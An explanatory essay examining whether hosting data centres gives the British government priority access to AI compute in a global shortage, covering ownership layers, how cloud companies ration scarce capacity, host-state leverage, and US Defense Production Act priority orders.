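# Whether Hosting Data Centres Gives a Government Priority Access to Compute in a Global Shortage

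## The claim and what a data centre consists of

A data centre is a building that houses computer servers, together with the power and cooling they need. Almost everything people do online runs through one, and the largest new ones are built to train and run AI models. The processing capacity they supply is usually called compute. Many governments want data centres on their own territory for reasons including investment, faster connections and the protection of sensitive data. Another reason they give is that if the world runs short of compute, a country that hosts data centres will be able to keep its hospitals, ministries and companies supplied.

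The British government has made this claim explicitly. *The Data Centre Covenant* (2026), from HM Treasury, the finance ministry, argues that domestic capacity will bring "more options to protect our national interests if global compute supply becomes constrained". "Options" is vague and could mean a legal order to a cloud company, a contract signed years earlier, or just a minister's phone call to a firm that wants its next planning permission. One of the Covenant's five tests for developers does concern access to compute for the NHS and other public services, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026).

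Alderson takes the opposite view in his blog post *Is datacentre sovereignty really that important?*: "Location buys you almost nothing." He argues that a privately owned data centre serves its owner's customers wherever they are, and that a government that wants compute should sign a contract for it.

A data centre usually consists of several parts, which different companies may own. Both claims are hard to test, partly because they rest on the assumption that it is one thing with one owner.

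### The layers and their owners

| Layer | What it is | Who may hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Land and building | The site, the shell, cooling and physical security | A property developer, a specialist landlord or a cloud company |
| Power connection | The right to draw a set amount of electricity from the grid | The developer, though the network company controls when the power arrives |
| Racks and accelerators | The servers and the chips, such as GPUs, that do the calculations AI needs | The landlord, a tenant or a cloud company |
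| Control plane | The software that decides which jobs run on which servers and who may use them | The operator (the company that runs the servers or sells services from them), possibly from another country |
| Model weights | The numbers that make up a trained AI model, without which it cannot run | The company that trained the model, or anyone at all if that company has released them |
| Customer contract | The right to use a given amount of capacity for a given time | An AI company, a bank, a ministry, in any country |

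The host state (the country where the building stands) has the most control over the top two rows, because it grants planning permission and regulates the grid. A hospital that wants to run an AI model in a crisis also needs the rest, and foreign companies may hold all four.

A planned site at Loughton in Essex had this kind of split. The developer was Nscale, a company that builds data centres for AI, and the customer was Microsoft. Nvidia was to supply the chips, 23,040 GB300 GPUs according to Radar Digital's *Microsoft exits Nscale AI project over power impasse* (2026). If the site had opened on those terms, a minister who wanted some of its capacity in an emergency would have had to deal with Microsoft at least as much as with Nscale.

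Nscale's planned AI data centre in Essex has not opened. Microsoft withdrew in October 2026, leaving the site without its only publicly announced customer, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft Withdraws From Nscale’s Planned Essex AI Data Center* (2026). Nobody has publicly explained the withdrawal. Separately, Nscale had learned that the grid could not supply enough power until the 2030s, although the data centre was due to open in 2027. Nscale is looking for ways to continue the project, but even with a developer and a chosen chip, the site cannot supply compute until it has power.

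How the layers divide depends on the type of data centre. Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues (2025), in *Data centres*, a briefing for MPs from the House of Commons Library, sort them by ownership, size and use:

- In an enterprise data centre, one organisation owns and runs the facility for its own purposes. A bank might keep its records in one.
- In a colocation data centre, a landlord provides the building, power, cooling and security, and tenants bring their own servers. In a variant, which the briefing calls co-hosting, the landlord owns the servers too and sells their capacity as a service.
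- Hyperscale data centres stand out by size. They can draw more than 100 megawatts (MW), and the main builders include Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the cloud companies that people call hyperscalers.
- AI data centres hold the specialised equipment for training large models.

These types overlap. A colocation site can be hyperscale in size and full of AI chips, and hyperscalers rent space as well as building their own. In the evidence annex to its compute strategy, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) put hyperscalers' leasing from wholesale colocation companies at 58% of Britain's data centres. The name of a site's operator is therefore a poor guide to who decides what runs there. For the question of priority, it is more useful to know who owns the servers and who has already bought time on them.

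### Training, inference and what can run short

AI uses compute for training and inference. Training creates a model and typically takes thousands of accelerators working in parallel for a long period. Inference is running the finished model each time somebody asks it a question or gives it a task. A single answer takes far less computation than training, but users ask for a great many. DSIT (2025) published modelling by the consultancy McKinsey in which inference grows from 16% of British compute demand in 2023 to between 57% and 71% in 2035.

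Losing training capacity in a shortage puts a company behind schedule, while a hospital that cannot run inference loses a working tool the same day. Most public bodies use models but do not build large ones, so priority for them would mostly mean priority for inference.

It is less clear that inference has to happen nearby. DSIT argues that generative AI needs data centres in the UK partly because users want fast responses. That seems right for a self-driving car but doubtful for a chatbot. Alderson puts the round trip from Britain to the American east coast at about 80 milliseconds, while Anthropic's Opus models take between 1.6 and 3.6 seconds to begin an answer. Distance matters even less for training, which DSIT accepts developers can do overseas. Speed is in any case a separate matter from scarcity, because a nearby server doesn't help users if it is busy with someone else's work.

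A compute shortage is a period when customers want more capacity than suppliers can deliver. Cloud companies had to ration capacity in 2020 and again in 2026. Shortages can have different causes. Chip factories may be unable to make enough accelerators. There may be chips but no electricity for them, as would have happened at Loughton. Or there may be enough of both, but not yet in a working data centre, because construction takes years.

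What hosting could do for a country depends partly on whether chips or power are scarce. If chips are scarce, a new building may stand empty, and the accelerators already in place become very valuable to whoever controls them. If power is scarce, chips will tend to go where there is spare grid capacity. Britain does not look well placed to attract them, since DSIT reported that its power cost around four times as much as American power in 2023 and that the total lead time for new sites was more than two years longer.

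### Two gigawatts now, six by 2030

The industry measures data centres by the power they can draw, since that limits how much equipment they can run. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology equates one gigawatt (GW) with about a million high-end GPUs. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Draft National Policy Statement for Data Centres* (2026) estimates that the UK has around 2 GW of capacity in about 220 facilities. The draft is a planning document for England and is open for consultation until January 2027.

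The government has not published the data behind this figure. Alexander (2026), in *Inside the reality of Britain's data centre boom*, separately counted 2.1 GW across 154 facilities, using trade directories, company websites and government data. The capacity totals are close but the site counts differ, which is unsurprising because Britain has no formal definition or register of data centres. DSIT's *Estimate of Data Centre Capacity* gave an older, lower official figure of 1.6 GW for Great Britain in 2024, but it covered only colocation sites and left out those that businesses run for themselves.

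All these figures are for maximum power. They do not show how many chips are installed or how heavily they are used, and Alexander reports that much of today's capacity is unused. Most of today's capacity also predates the AI boom. In her data, 93 of the 154 sites are smaller than 10 MW, and only one, near Cardiff, is larger than 100 MW.

HM Treasury estimates that the national interest will require 6 GW of AI data centre capacity by 2030. *Data centres* (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026), a newer edition of the Commons Library briefing, gives the same figure for data centre capacity in general. DSIT's annex could support either reading. In one passage DSIT aims for at least 6 GW of "AI-ready capacity", but in McKinsey's middle scenario total British demand in 2030, including ordinary computing, is 6.3 GW. Britain would have to triple its current capacity to reach 6 GW in general, but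 reaching 6 GW of AI capacity would take a far larger increase, because McKinsey put British AI capacity in 2025 at only about 0.5 GW. DSIT warned that without new policies total supply might reach just 3.3 GW by 2030.

### What "priority access" could mean, and for whom

Priority access is a place ahead of other customers when there is not enough for everyone. A government could have it in three quite different senses:

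- **A legal power.** A statute lets ministers order a supplier to serve them first, or lets them take over its property.
- **A practical ability.** Officials can actually get the servers to do the work they want. That takes passwords, engineers, software and a usable model as well as machines.
- **A prior entitlement.** The government has agreed terms before the shortage begins, for instance by paying for reserved capacity, which a supplier holds for one customer whether or not that customer uses it.

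A government can have a legal power over compute, a practical ability to use it, or an entitlement to it without having the other two. If it has a strong statute but no access to the control plane, it has power over the building but, in effect, can't use the servers inside. A ministry that rents servers in Norway has an entitlement without hosting anything. Hosting a data centre clearly helps a government's legal power, because courts and police can reach a building on their own soil. It may also help its practical ability. Hosting doesn't create an entitlement by itself, though a government can demand one in return for permission to build.

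DSIT describes "sovereign compute" as infrastructure in the UK that the government could own or directly control. Its examples are public supercomputers, such as Isambard-AI in Bristol, and capacity that the government rents in British data centres. They do not include a private company's data centre that is simply located in Britain.

Priority could go to the state itself. DSIT's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025), for example, promises dedicated compute to two government bodies, the AI Security Institute and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. Priority could also go to public services, above all the NHS, or to everyone in the country, including small firms with a monthly chatbot subscription. Politicians switch between these groups, but the groups need very different amounts of compute. In McKinsey's middle scenario, the whole British public sector needs 0.2 GW in 2030, and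 private users need 6.1 GW.

A government could obtain the smaller amount of compute through an ordinary, though large, purchase. It is equivalent to roughly 200,000 high-end GPUs, or about twenty times the combined capacity of Isambard-AI and Dawn in Cambridge. Giving all British users priority would require a claim on about thirty times as much compute, which other customers would have to give up. A government might therefore be able to protect the NHS in a shortage but not the economy, and protecting the NHS would not require 6 GW of data centres.

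The word "priority" has another meaning in British policy. When the government made data centres part of critical national infrastructure in September 2024, it offered them "prioritised access to security agencies", as the news site The Record reported. This means the state helps data centres during an attack or a breakdown, but it does not give the state a claim on compute.

### Data residency is a different thing

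People often confuse priority access with data residency, a requirement that certain data be stored and processed in a particular country. The case for residency rests on privacy and law. The law firm Macfarlanes argues in *Data centres at the intersection of sovereignty and innovation* that health, financial and national security data need domestic facilities to limit their exposure to foreign legal claims and subpoenas. DSIT gives the example of Congenica, which did all its analysis for the NHS Genomic Medicine Service within the UK. Even Alderson accepts that some data should perhaps stay in the country, and thinks a simple regulation would ensure this.

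Data residency rules determine where a job may run, but do not guarantee that it will run when capacity is short. If an NHS trust must keep its patient data in Britain and has reserved no capacity, its supplier can still have no servers available for it. The rule may even leave the trust worse off than other customers, because it cannot move the work to a data centre with spare capacity in Frankfurt.

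Hosting more data centres in Britain improves access to compute only for users who are restricted to buying British capacity, because it gives them a larger stock to draw on. But they share that stock with every other customer its owners choose to serve, including customers abroad who can buy elsewhere and may be willing to pay more.

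## How an owner decides who gets scarce capacity

If compute runs short and no government steps in, the company that owns the servers chooses whom to serve. If that company is a hyperscaler or a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic), Alderson writes, then a data centre in Slough "serves their global demand - not ours". His argument has four premises:

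1. The owner of the servers decides whose work they do.
2. The owner sells to the whole world and has no reason to prefer the customers next door.
3. The British state can't make the owner prefer them just because the building is in Britain.
4. A contract can secure compute for a customer wherever the servers are.

The claim that owners have no reason to favour the host country is economic, and can fairly be tested against how these companies make money. The claim that a state can't compel them is legal. It is true in the narrow sense that having a data centre on its territory doesn't by itself give a state that power, but a parliament can create the power by statute. The claim about contracts is both economic and legal, since a contract secures capacity only if the supplier either finds it worthwhile to keep its promise or fears being taken to court for breaking it, and if no other government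 blocks delivery.

### What an owner weighs

Cloud companies rarely publish the full order in which they would serve customers in a shortage, but their incentives suggest one.

An owner's own work competes with its customers' work for the same chips. A hyperscaler runs its office software and AI assistant on them, and a frontier lab uses them to train its next model. Renting out every chip at shortage prices would bring in more money this year. But *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) points out that a company that develops models also benefits later from the compute it uses, because stronger models attract more customers and help to build the next generation. Such an owner may keep chips for research while paying customers wait.

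Among customers, those with reserved capacity are in the best position, because an owner that lets them down faces refunds, perhaps a lawsuit, and the loss of some of its largest accounts. On-demand customers, who pay by the hour or by the request, are not guaranteed a server, so they share what is left. The owner can raise the price until enough of them drop out, or hold the price and set quotas on how much each account may use. High prices favour the richest customers, and quotas tend to favour established accounts over new ones. A hospital that first asks for GPUs during a shortage does badly under both methods.

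Location matters when the owner decides where each job should run. A large cloud company sells capacity by cloud region, a group of data centres offered as a single location. It can send a simple chatbot question to any region with free servers. Other jobs have to stay in a particular region because the law requires it or because the customer's databases are there.

Microsoft offers its customers about 10,000 AI services, but only around 1,500 of them run in the UK on models that are also in the UK. Hugh Milward, who heads corporate affairs for Microsoft in the UK, gave these figures to MPs in the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). A British firm that uses one of the other services already depends on servers abroad. However, the figures count services, not usage, and the 1,500 may well account for most British usage.

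This order of service does not depend on a customer's nationality, which supports Alderson's economic premise. But British servers may mostly serve British users anyway. Dawn Childs is a director of Pure Data Centres Group, which builds sites for hyperscalers. In June she told the inquiry behind the Environmental Audit Committee's *Risks and opportunities to the sustainability of data centres in the UK* (2026) that her customers want to grow in Britain only to meet existing demand, such as from banks. The hyperscalers would rather put large AI sites in the Nordic countries, where power is much cheaper.

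If Childs is right, Alderson's description fits a giant AI campus better than an ordinary cloud region in Slough. Oliver Hayes of the environmental charity Global Action Plan challenged Childs at the same hearing, pointing to plans for 1 GW sites at Elsham in Lincolnshire and at Blyth. Sites of that size would have far more capacity to sell to the rest of the world. Owners have also not promised to keep to the local pattern that Childs described. They serve nearby customers from nearby servers because it is profitable, and in a shortage a foreign customer might pay more.

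### Hyperscaler, lab and landlord

A hyperscaler has the most room to adjust. It can move work between regions, slow down its own products, raise prices or turn new customers away. Whether it owns the building or leases space for its own servers makes little difference. Microsoft leased space in Britain at first, according to Milward.

A frontier lab that runs its own racks has even less reason to care about geography. It sells access to a small number of models, and it handles requests from Leeds and Lyon in much the same way. In a shortage, it mainly decides how much capacity to take away from research, then how to divide the rest between business contracts and individual subscribers. It has little need for a British site unless customers or regulators ask for one.

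A landlord that only leases data centre space has almost no say in who gets scarce compute. VIRTUS runs 13 sites in the UK with close to 225 MW of installed IT capacity, and its chief executive, Adam Eaton, told the Environmental Audit Committee in July that this makes it the country's largest data centre operator. He also said that users on their devices drive demand and that VIRTUS is just supporting it. Eaton was defending the industry's environmental record, but his remark also describes a landlord's position in a shortage. Once VIRTUS has let a hall to a tenant with its own servers, the tenant decides what they do, so a minister seeking compute would probably need to ask the tenant rather than VIRTUS.

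### A worked example

Suppose a cloud company has 1,000 MW of servers worldwide, and in a shortage its customers want 1,500 MW. Users in country A want 50 MW of that, users in a large country B want 1,200 MW, and users elsewhere want 250 MW. The table shows what A's users get under different arrangements, first if A hosts 100 MW and B hosts the other 900 MW, and then if B hosts all 1,000 MW.

| Arrangement | A hosts 100 MW | A hosts nothing |
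|---|---|---|
| The company rations everyone equally | 33 MW | 33 MW |
| A orders the company to serve local users first | 50 MW | 33 MW |
| A's users hold a sound contract for 50 MW anywhere | 50 MW | 50 MW |
| B orders the company to serve B's users first | 17 MW | 0 MW |
| A and B both order the company to serve their own users first | 50 MW | 0 MW |

Under equal rationing, everyone gets two thirds of what they want (1,000 ÷ 1,500), which is about 33 MW for A's users. The racks in A could supply twice what these users want, but hosting the racks doesn't increase their share. They would get the same 33 MW if A hosted 300 MW.

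An enforceable local-first order raises their share to the full 50 MW. The company then has 950 MW for the other 1,450 MW of demand, so everyone else gets 65.5% of what they want instead of 66.7%. A small country's priority takes very little capacity from the others, provided that few countries insist on it. A contract achieves the same result without any racks in A if the supplier has the capacity, keeps its word and is free to do so.

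Equal rationing is a generous assumption for users without contracts. Suppose customers with reservations account for 800 MW of the demand and the company serves them in full. That leaves 200 MW for the remaining 700 MW of demand. If A's users all buy on demand, they get 200 ÷ 700 of the 50 MW they need, or about 14 MW, even though there is 100 MW of servers nearby. So far Alderson looks right, since the amount A's users get depends heavily on what they have signed and not at all on where the servers are.

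He seems less likely to be right if other governments intervene. The Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty, Security, Scale* (2025) warns that in a shortage "otherwise trusted partners could prioritise their own national usage", which would leave the UK at risk. In the example, B's local-first order gives its users all 900 MW of the servers in B, three quarters of what they want. If the company then shares the 100 MW in A among everyone else, who want 300 MW in total, A's users get a third of the 50 MW they want, or about 17 MW. A can raise this to 50 MW with its own local-first order. A country with no servers cannot do the same, and its contract for capacity anywhere is in effect a contract for capacity in B. The zeros in the table assume that B's order covers work for foreign customers and that the company has no servers in a third country. A buyer could reduce the risk by spreading its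 contracts over several countries.

Location also matters for customers who must process their data inside A. If these customers, such as hospitals and banks, account for 20 MW of A's demand and the company has 100 MW in A, equal rationing gives them the same two thirds of their demand as everyone else, about 13 MW. If the company has no racks in A, they get nothing. They need a contract for capacity in A, because one that the company can fill from any location doesn't help them. If A hosts only 10 MW, they can have at most 10 MW, even when the company has idle servers abroad and there is no global shortage.

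Local racks therefore limit how much these customers can get, but once A hosts 20 MW for them, more racks don't raise that limit. They may still help indirectly, because if the shortage is only local, the company can move other customers' work abroad and give the space to the hospitals without losing a sale.

A large part of the dispute is over how much of Britain's demand is of this kind. The Tony Blair Institute counts sensitive data among its reasons for making domestic capacity a national priority, while Alderson calls such work "a tiny sliver of total AI demand". The two sides disagree less than these statements suggest. Tone Langengen, a policy adviser at the Institute, told the Environmental Audit Committee that Britain could get some of its inference from elsewhere in Europe and the world but needed some at home for national security and for services such as the NHS, though she thought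 the amount was "really uncertain".

### Bargaining with a company that can't easily leave

A government may not need a law if it has something the owner wants to keep. Phillips-Robins and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, argue that a government can more easily regulate, inspect and negotiate with a company that has sunk capital into its territory than with one that serves it from another continent. They concede that foreigners still largely operate a foreign company's data centre, and that the host country does not automatically control the models there.

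They estimate that a 100 MW facility with Nvidia's Blackwell chips earns nearly $200 million a month at full capacity. If the government of country A credibly threatened to close the site in the example, the company would stand to lose all of that. Serving A's users in full would mean moving about 17 MW from foreign customers to local ones. If the local customers pay the same price, the company loses hardly any revenue, although it annoys some of its other customers and may break promises to them. A firm request from a minister could then be enough to make the company give way.

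Phillips-Robins and colleagues go further and compare hosting with membership of OPEC, the oil exporters' group. They write that even a single-digit share of the world's AI infrastructure would probably be enough to impose real costs if the host could credibly take it offline. Britain might qualify on size, since the Tony Blair Institute put its share of the world's computing power at about 3% in 2025, although much of that was not suited to AI. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) treats the same leverage as a danger to the United States. If much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, host states could use that dependence in a diplomatic dispute, and the cost of relocation would make it hard to escape. An American think tank's worry about this is some evidence that the leverage is real, but the worry is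 mainly about the huge clusters that develop frontier models, and Britain has few of those.

The comparison with oil is weak in one respect, because an oil exporter that cuts production hopes to gain from the higher price, whereas a host state in a compute shortage wants more compute. Closing the site would hurt the host country's hospitals and banks, and the company would know it. If the company gave in to one host, it could also expect the same demand from all the others.

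The host's bargaining power also depends on how much of the investment the owner can't move. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite research by Bank of America that puts chips and other IT equipment at about 80% of the capital cost of a current data centre. Owners replace this equipment every three to six years, so a company under pressure from the host government can send its next generation of chips to another country, even though it can't move the building. The owner has less freedom in the short run, because a site with a working power connection is hard to replace. The same paper estimates that a one-year delay costs a 100 MW American data centre about $550 million over its life. The host's bargaining power is therefore probably strongest in a crisis that lasts for months, and it weakens if the government keeps using it.

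The capital that cannot leave may also belong to a landlord rather than to the company that owns the servers. Clinton Hasell of Kao Data, a British data centre developer, told the Business and Trade Committee that the infrastructure for a medium-sized site of 36 MW costs £500 million before any servers go in. In a dispute, Kao would be stuck with that building, while its tenants could take their servers away. The government would therefore have the most leverage over Kao, which has no compute to give.

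A host can also bargain over things a company still hopes to get. According to Milward, Microsoft is planning capacity in the north of England that it cannot switch on until 2033 because of grid connection delays. A company in that position has a reason to stay on good terms with the government, whatever it has already built.

### The option to legislate later

HM Treasury's phrase "more options" makes most sense as an argument about time. Parliament can legislate quickly in an emergency, as it did when it passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 within a week. But Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a typical large data centre project in the UK takes 34 months from approval to running chips. A country that already hosts data centres can therefore wait for a shortage before deciding whether to order local priority. Without them, it could pass the same law but would have no servers to apply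 it to for almost three years.

The option argument is a better answer to Alderson than the claim that location gives Britain priority today, because he describes the starting position and the option concerns what a government could do next. The option's value depends on how likely a severe shortage is and whether a contract signed beforehand would solve the problem for less money.

If investors expect Britain to take capacity from their customers in a shortage, they may build elsewhere, or keep their newest chips and most valuable work out of the country. Alderson similarly thinks Britain could not raise tax far without driving data centres away. A government that wants both investment and the power to take capacity in a shortage has an incentive to say little about that power, which may be one reason the word "options" is so vague.

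The option's value is also limited by how well the law can enforce it. A cooperative company could fairly easily follow an order to put British users first, because it already has the software to rank customers. If the company refuses, officials need some other way to get the servers to run British users' work, and Alderson thinks a state that tried to seize the servers would end up with very little.

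### If cables or foreign services fail

A country may also lose access to foreign compute for reasons other than price. Phillips-Robins and colleagues list sanctions, export controls, changes in company policy, and physical or cyber attacks. A country cannot stockpile AI services as it can oil or medicines. The Tony Blair Institute makes a similar case for local capacity, arguing that services essential to running the country must continue in all circumstances.

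Alderson replies that a Britain cut off from frontier models would almost certainly have lost most big cloud services too. In that case, email, video calls and card payments would stop or run at a much lower level, and losing Claude, Anthropic's AI model, would be "the least of society's worries". This doesn't really answer the point, because a country with so much at stake has more reason to want servers at home, and those servers could be running payments.

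A stronger reply is that local servers help only in some kinds of failure. If an undersea cable breaks, a British data centre can keep running, as long as it has the models and can operate without instructions from abroad. But if the company withdraws its service, or its home government makes it do so, the data centre may stop working along with the rest of the service. Phillips-Robins and colleagues accept that even a site that keeps running will fall behind without updates from the model's developer.

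Milward told MPs that the security of data depends on how well a company plans for failure, rather than on keeping the data within national borders. Microsoft has an interest in this view because it sells services from all over the world, but recent events support the view. Brookings recounts that Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East on 1 March 2026. Customers there who had kept everything in local data centres would have been worse off than those with a second copy on another continent. Resilience is therefore a reason to have some capacity at home and some abroad.

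### Who wants British owners, and what they sell

Several people who disagree with Alderson about how much sovereignty matters agree with him that location alone does not bring it. Arka Chanda of the Centre for Economic Transition Expertise at the London School of Economics told the Environmental Audit Committee that storing and processing data in the UK was strategically important, but that many of the companies that build and deploy AI models are American and siting data centres onshore would not be enough to deal with this. The Labour MP Clive Lewis complains in *We must take back control of our data centres* that Britain has welcomed £45 billion of investment without settling who governs the sites, and that this leaves the United States in charge by default. He wants public control rather than a better purchasing contract.

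Domestic cloud firms want customers to move to British suppliers. In *Rogue AI is a wake-up call for UK digital sovereignty*, Mark Boost (2026) calls for an end to the country's over-reliance on "sovereign-washed" cloud providers, which market their services as sovereign while a foreign parent or government keeps control. Boost runs Civo, a British cloud company that competes with the American hyperscalers, so he would gain from the change. Hasell, who warned MPs that if inference moves overseas "we lose control and access", has a similar interest because his company makes its money by leasing data centre space in Britain.

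Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong, and British ownership would remove one real risk, that a foreign government could give orders to the parent company. But in a shortage, a British cloud company would still have to choose between a local hospital on an on-demand account and a foreign bank that had reserved capacity or offered twice the price. Unless a contract or legal order favoured the hospital, the company would have the same reasons as Microsoft or Amazon to serve the bank.

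## What priority and emergency laws let a government order

Several legislatures have passed laws that let a government do something close to what Alderson ruled out in the third premise, which was that Britain can't make an owner prefer British users just because its servers are in Britain. Some of these laws allow priority-rated orders, which are paid contracts that a supplier must fill before its other orders. Others allow requisition, the compulsory taking or use of private property. In a compute shortage, a priority order would probably be more practical than requisition, because the company would keep running its own servers and only have to change whom it served.

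### How the American system works

The United States has the most developed system of priority orders. Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. Its core provision, section 101, lets the president require companies to accept contracts that promote the national defence and to perform them before any others. It also lets the president allocate "materials, services, and facilities" for the same purpose (Counsel Stack, *Priority in contracts and orders*).

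"National defense" has a much broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It includes energy production, homeland security, emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024), the part of the Commerce Department that administers most priority orders. A government could therefore use the Act in peacetime to seek compute for fire services or the power grid.

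The Bureau's rulebook is called the Defense Priorities and Allocations System. Suppose the Department of Homeland Security needs 20 MW of servers for emergency services, and the cloud company it approaches has already sold all its capacity. The process would go roughly like this:

1. The secretary of homeland security states in writing that the programme is necessary or appropriate for national defence. The secretaries of defence and energy can do the same in their own fields.
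2. An authorised agency signs a contract that carries a priority rating, a delivery date, a signature and a statement that the order is rated. Commerce has authorised five agencies to do this: the Departments of Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services, and the General Services Administration, a central purchasing body.
3. The company accepts or rejects the order. It normally has 15 working days to answer, or 10 for the higher rating, but in an emergency the agency can demand an answer within hours.
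4. The company reschedules its other work as far as it must to meet the delivery date.
5. If it needs anything from its own suppliers to fill the order, it places rated orders with them, and they do the same with theirs.

A DO-rated order takes priority over all unrated orders, and a DX-rated order, which the Pentagon's leaders reserve for the most urgent programmes, also takes priority over DO orders. A supplier has to delay other orders only if it can't otherwise fill the rated order on time. In the Bureau's example, a supplier with a DO order due on 3 June receives a DX order due on 15 July. If it can meet both dates, it doesn't have to change its schedule. Similarly, a cloud company with 20 MW of idle servers could fill a rated order for 20 MW without taking anything from its other customers, but a company with no idle servers would have to cut its other customers' capacity by 20 MW.

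A company may refuse a rated order only on narrow grounds, such as when the buyer won't accept its normal terms of sale or the order is for something it doesn't supply. It may not refuse because it has promised the capacity to unrated customers, which is the reason a cloud company would most likely give in a shortage. If it can't meet the requested date, it must offer the earliest date it can.

A company may also refuse to hand over anything it makes or holds only for its own use, provided it has filled no orders for it in the past two years. A frontier lab might try to rely on this exception for a separate cluster it has used only for its own research, but a cluster that serves customers clearly falls outside it.

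A rating entitles the government to priority but not to a lower price. The Bureau notes that firms need not cut their prices for rated orders or give them better terms than comparable unrated ones. In a shortage, an agency placing a rated order would pay the market price.

The penalties for wilfully disobeying an order are a fine of up to $10,000, which is trivial for a hyperscaler, and up to a year in prison. The government can also ask a court to order compliance. Most companies have little reason to resist anyway, because they get paid and Section 707 of the Act shields them from damages for anything that results, directly or indirectly, from complying, including failures to supply other customers.

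McDonnell Douglas relied on this protection after it delivered jets late to Eastern Air Lines during the Vietnam War. A jury awarded the airline more than $24 million, but in 1976 a federal appeals court overturned the award and held that the protection could cover priority that officials had requested informally. The protection could therefore also cover a cloud company that gives the US government priority at an official's informal request, even before anyone signs a rated order.

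The power to allocate goes further, because it doesn't depend on a particular contract. One kind of allocation order, the set-aside, requires a company to hold back capacity for rated orders that the government expects to place later. A set-aside for cloud companies would legally require them to reserve computing capacity. American governments have rarely used allocation, but in April 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used it to keep certain masks and gloves from leaving the country.

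The Act doesn't let the government take over a data centre. Its original version included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that power expire in 1953, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. Section 18 of the Selective Service Act still allows the president to take possession of a plant whose owner refuses certain military orders. Without a statute like that, the president has a weak legal case for seizing property. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to seize the country's steel mills.

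### Whether the Act covers cloud computing

The Act was written for tanks and steel, but its definitions are broad enough to include cloud computing, though they don't mention it. The Bureau's definition of "services" covers any effort needed for the use of an industrial resource, or for "other national defense programs and activities". Running an agency's emergency software on rented servers seems to fit that definition. "Facilities" covers all buildings except farms, churches and private homes, together with services relating to their use, so it would include a data centre. "Materials" covers components and products, including chips.

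Commerce also has authority over everything the president has not assigned to another department. Health resources, for example, are assigned to the Department of Health and Human Services. That department may still place a rated order for industrial resources that a health programme needs, so compute for hospitals should qualify. No court appears to have ruled on whether cloud services fall under the Act, and a company might argue that they don't, but the text favours the government.

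It is less clear whether the government could use the Act to give all American users priority. Congress largely withdrew the power to control the civilian market in 1953, but kept an exception for cases in which the demands of defence would otherwise cause serious disruption and hardship in that market. President Trump relied on this exception in March 2020, when he found by executive order that ventilators and protective equipment met the test. A bill now before Congress (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would narrow the exception by generally limiting control over the civilian distribution of a material to one year, with a possible extension of 180 days.

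A government therefore needs much less justification to place a rated order for one agency's servers than to divide the country's compute among banks, shops and chatbot users.

### Threats to use it on AI companies

Presidents have used the Act for very different purposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* mentions missile production and deliveries of baby formula. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes money for energy projects, including a gas pipeline from Pennsylvania to New York. That money comes from the Act's funding provisions rather than its priority orders.

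The Act's use on AI has been more limited. In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Act to make companies report on the training of very powerful models and on large computing clusters. The order gave the government information but no computing capacity, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said the Pentagon had threatened to invoke the Act to make the company remove restrictions on its model, Claude. The rules on priority orders fit that demand for a different product less well than a demand for more of something the company already sells.

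Another reported threat concerned chips. According to *The Washington Post*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and other officials discussed using the Act as leverage over Nvidia's board to get its chief executive, Jensen Huang, reinstated. The Pentagon told Newsweek that the discussions never happened (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). An unnamed administration official had said that the law could force Nvidia to move more production to military projects. The official was right about the law whether or not the discussions took place, because the Act applies much more clearly to chips than to cloud services.

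No public record shows that a cloud company has displaced a customer to fill a rated order. Some military computing contracts may well carry a DO rating, because the Pentagon routinely puts one on most of its purchases. But a rating has little effect when there is enough computing capacity for everyone, so these contracts would be little evidence of how ratings would work in a shortage.

American authorities have come closer to rationing data centres through the electricity supply. *Emergency order by US to 'prevent blackouts' could affect data centres* (Combs, October 2026) reported that a federal emergency order allowed a power distributor to direct large users to back-up supplies if needed. Such an order can help keep the power on in hospitals by moving a data centre onto its generators, but it doesn't determine which customers the data centre serves.

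### A law with an expiry date

Most of the Defense Production Act is temporary, and Congress must keep renewing it. A stopgap spending law moved the expiry date from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The clause is in the Congressional Record (2026) for 1 September, and GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* reports that the law was signed on 2 September. A separate bill would renew the Act for five years and amend it in several ways, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026*.

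Congress will probably renew the Act again, as it has at least 53 times by Taxpayers for Common Sense's count. But it has sometimes renewed it late, letting it lapse from October 1990 to August 1991 and again in October and November 2025.

Haynes Boone's *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* explains that during such a gap, agencies can't sign new rated contracts or add a rating to an existing one. But the law firm thinks they can arguably still place new rated orders under certain framework contracts, if those contracts already carried a rating. The Congressional Research Service lists section 707, which protects against lawsuits, among the few provisions that never expire. Even in the country with the strongest priority law, then, some of the benefit depends on what the government has signed beforehand, so an agency that worries about a compute shortage would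 do well to sign a rated framework contract early.

### How a foreign government can get an American rating

A foreign government can benefit from the Act without hosting a data centre. The Act defines national defence to include "military or critical infrastructure assistance to any foreign nation". A foreign ministry of defence can ask the Pentagon for help with an order it has placed with an American company. If the Pentagon agrees, the order can receive a rating and go ahead of the company's unrated orders, including those from American customers.

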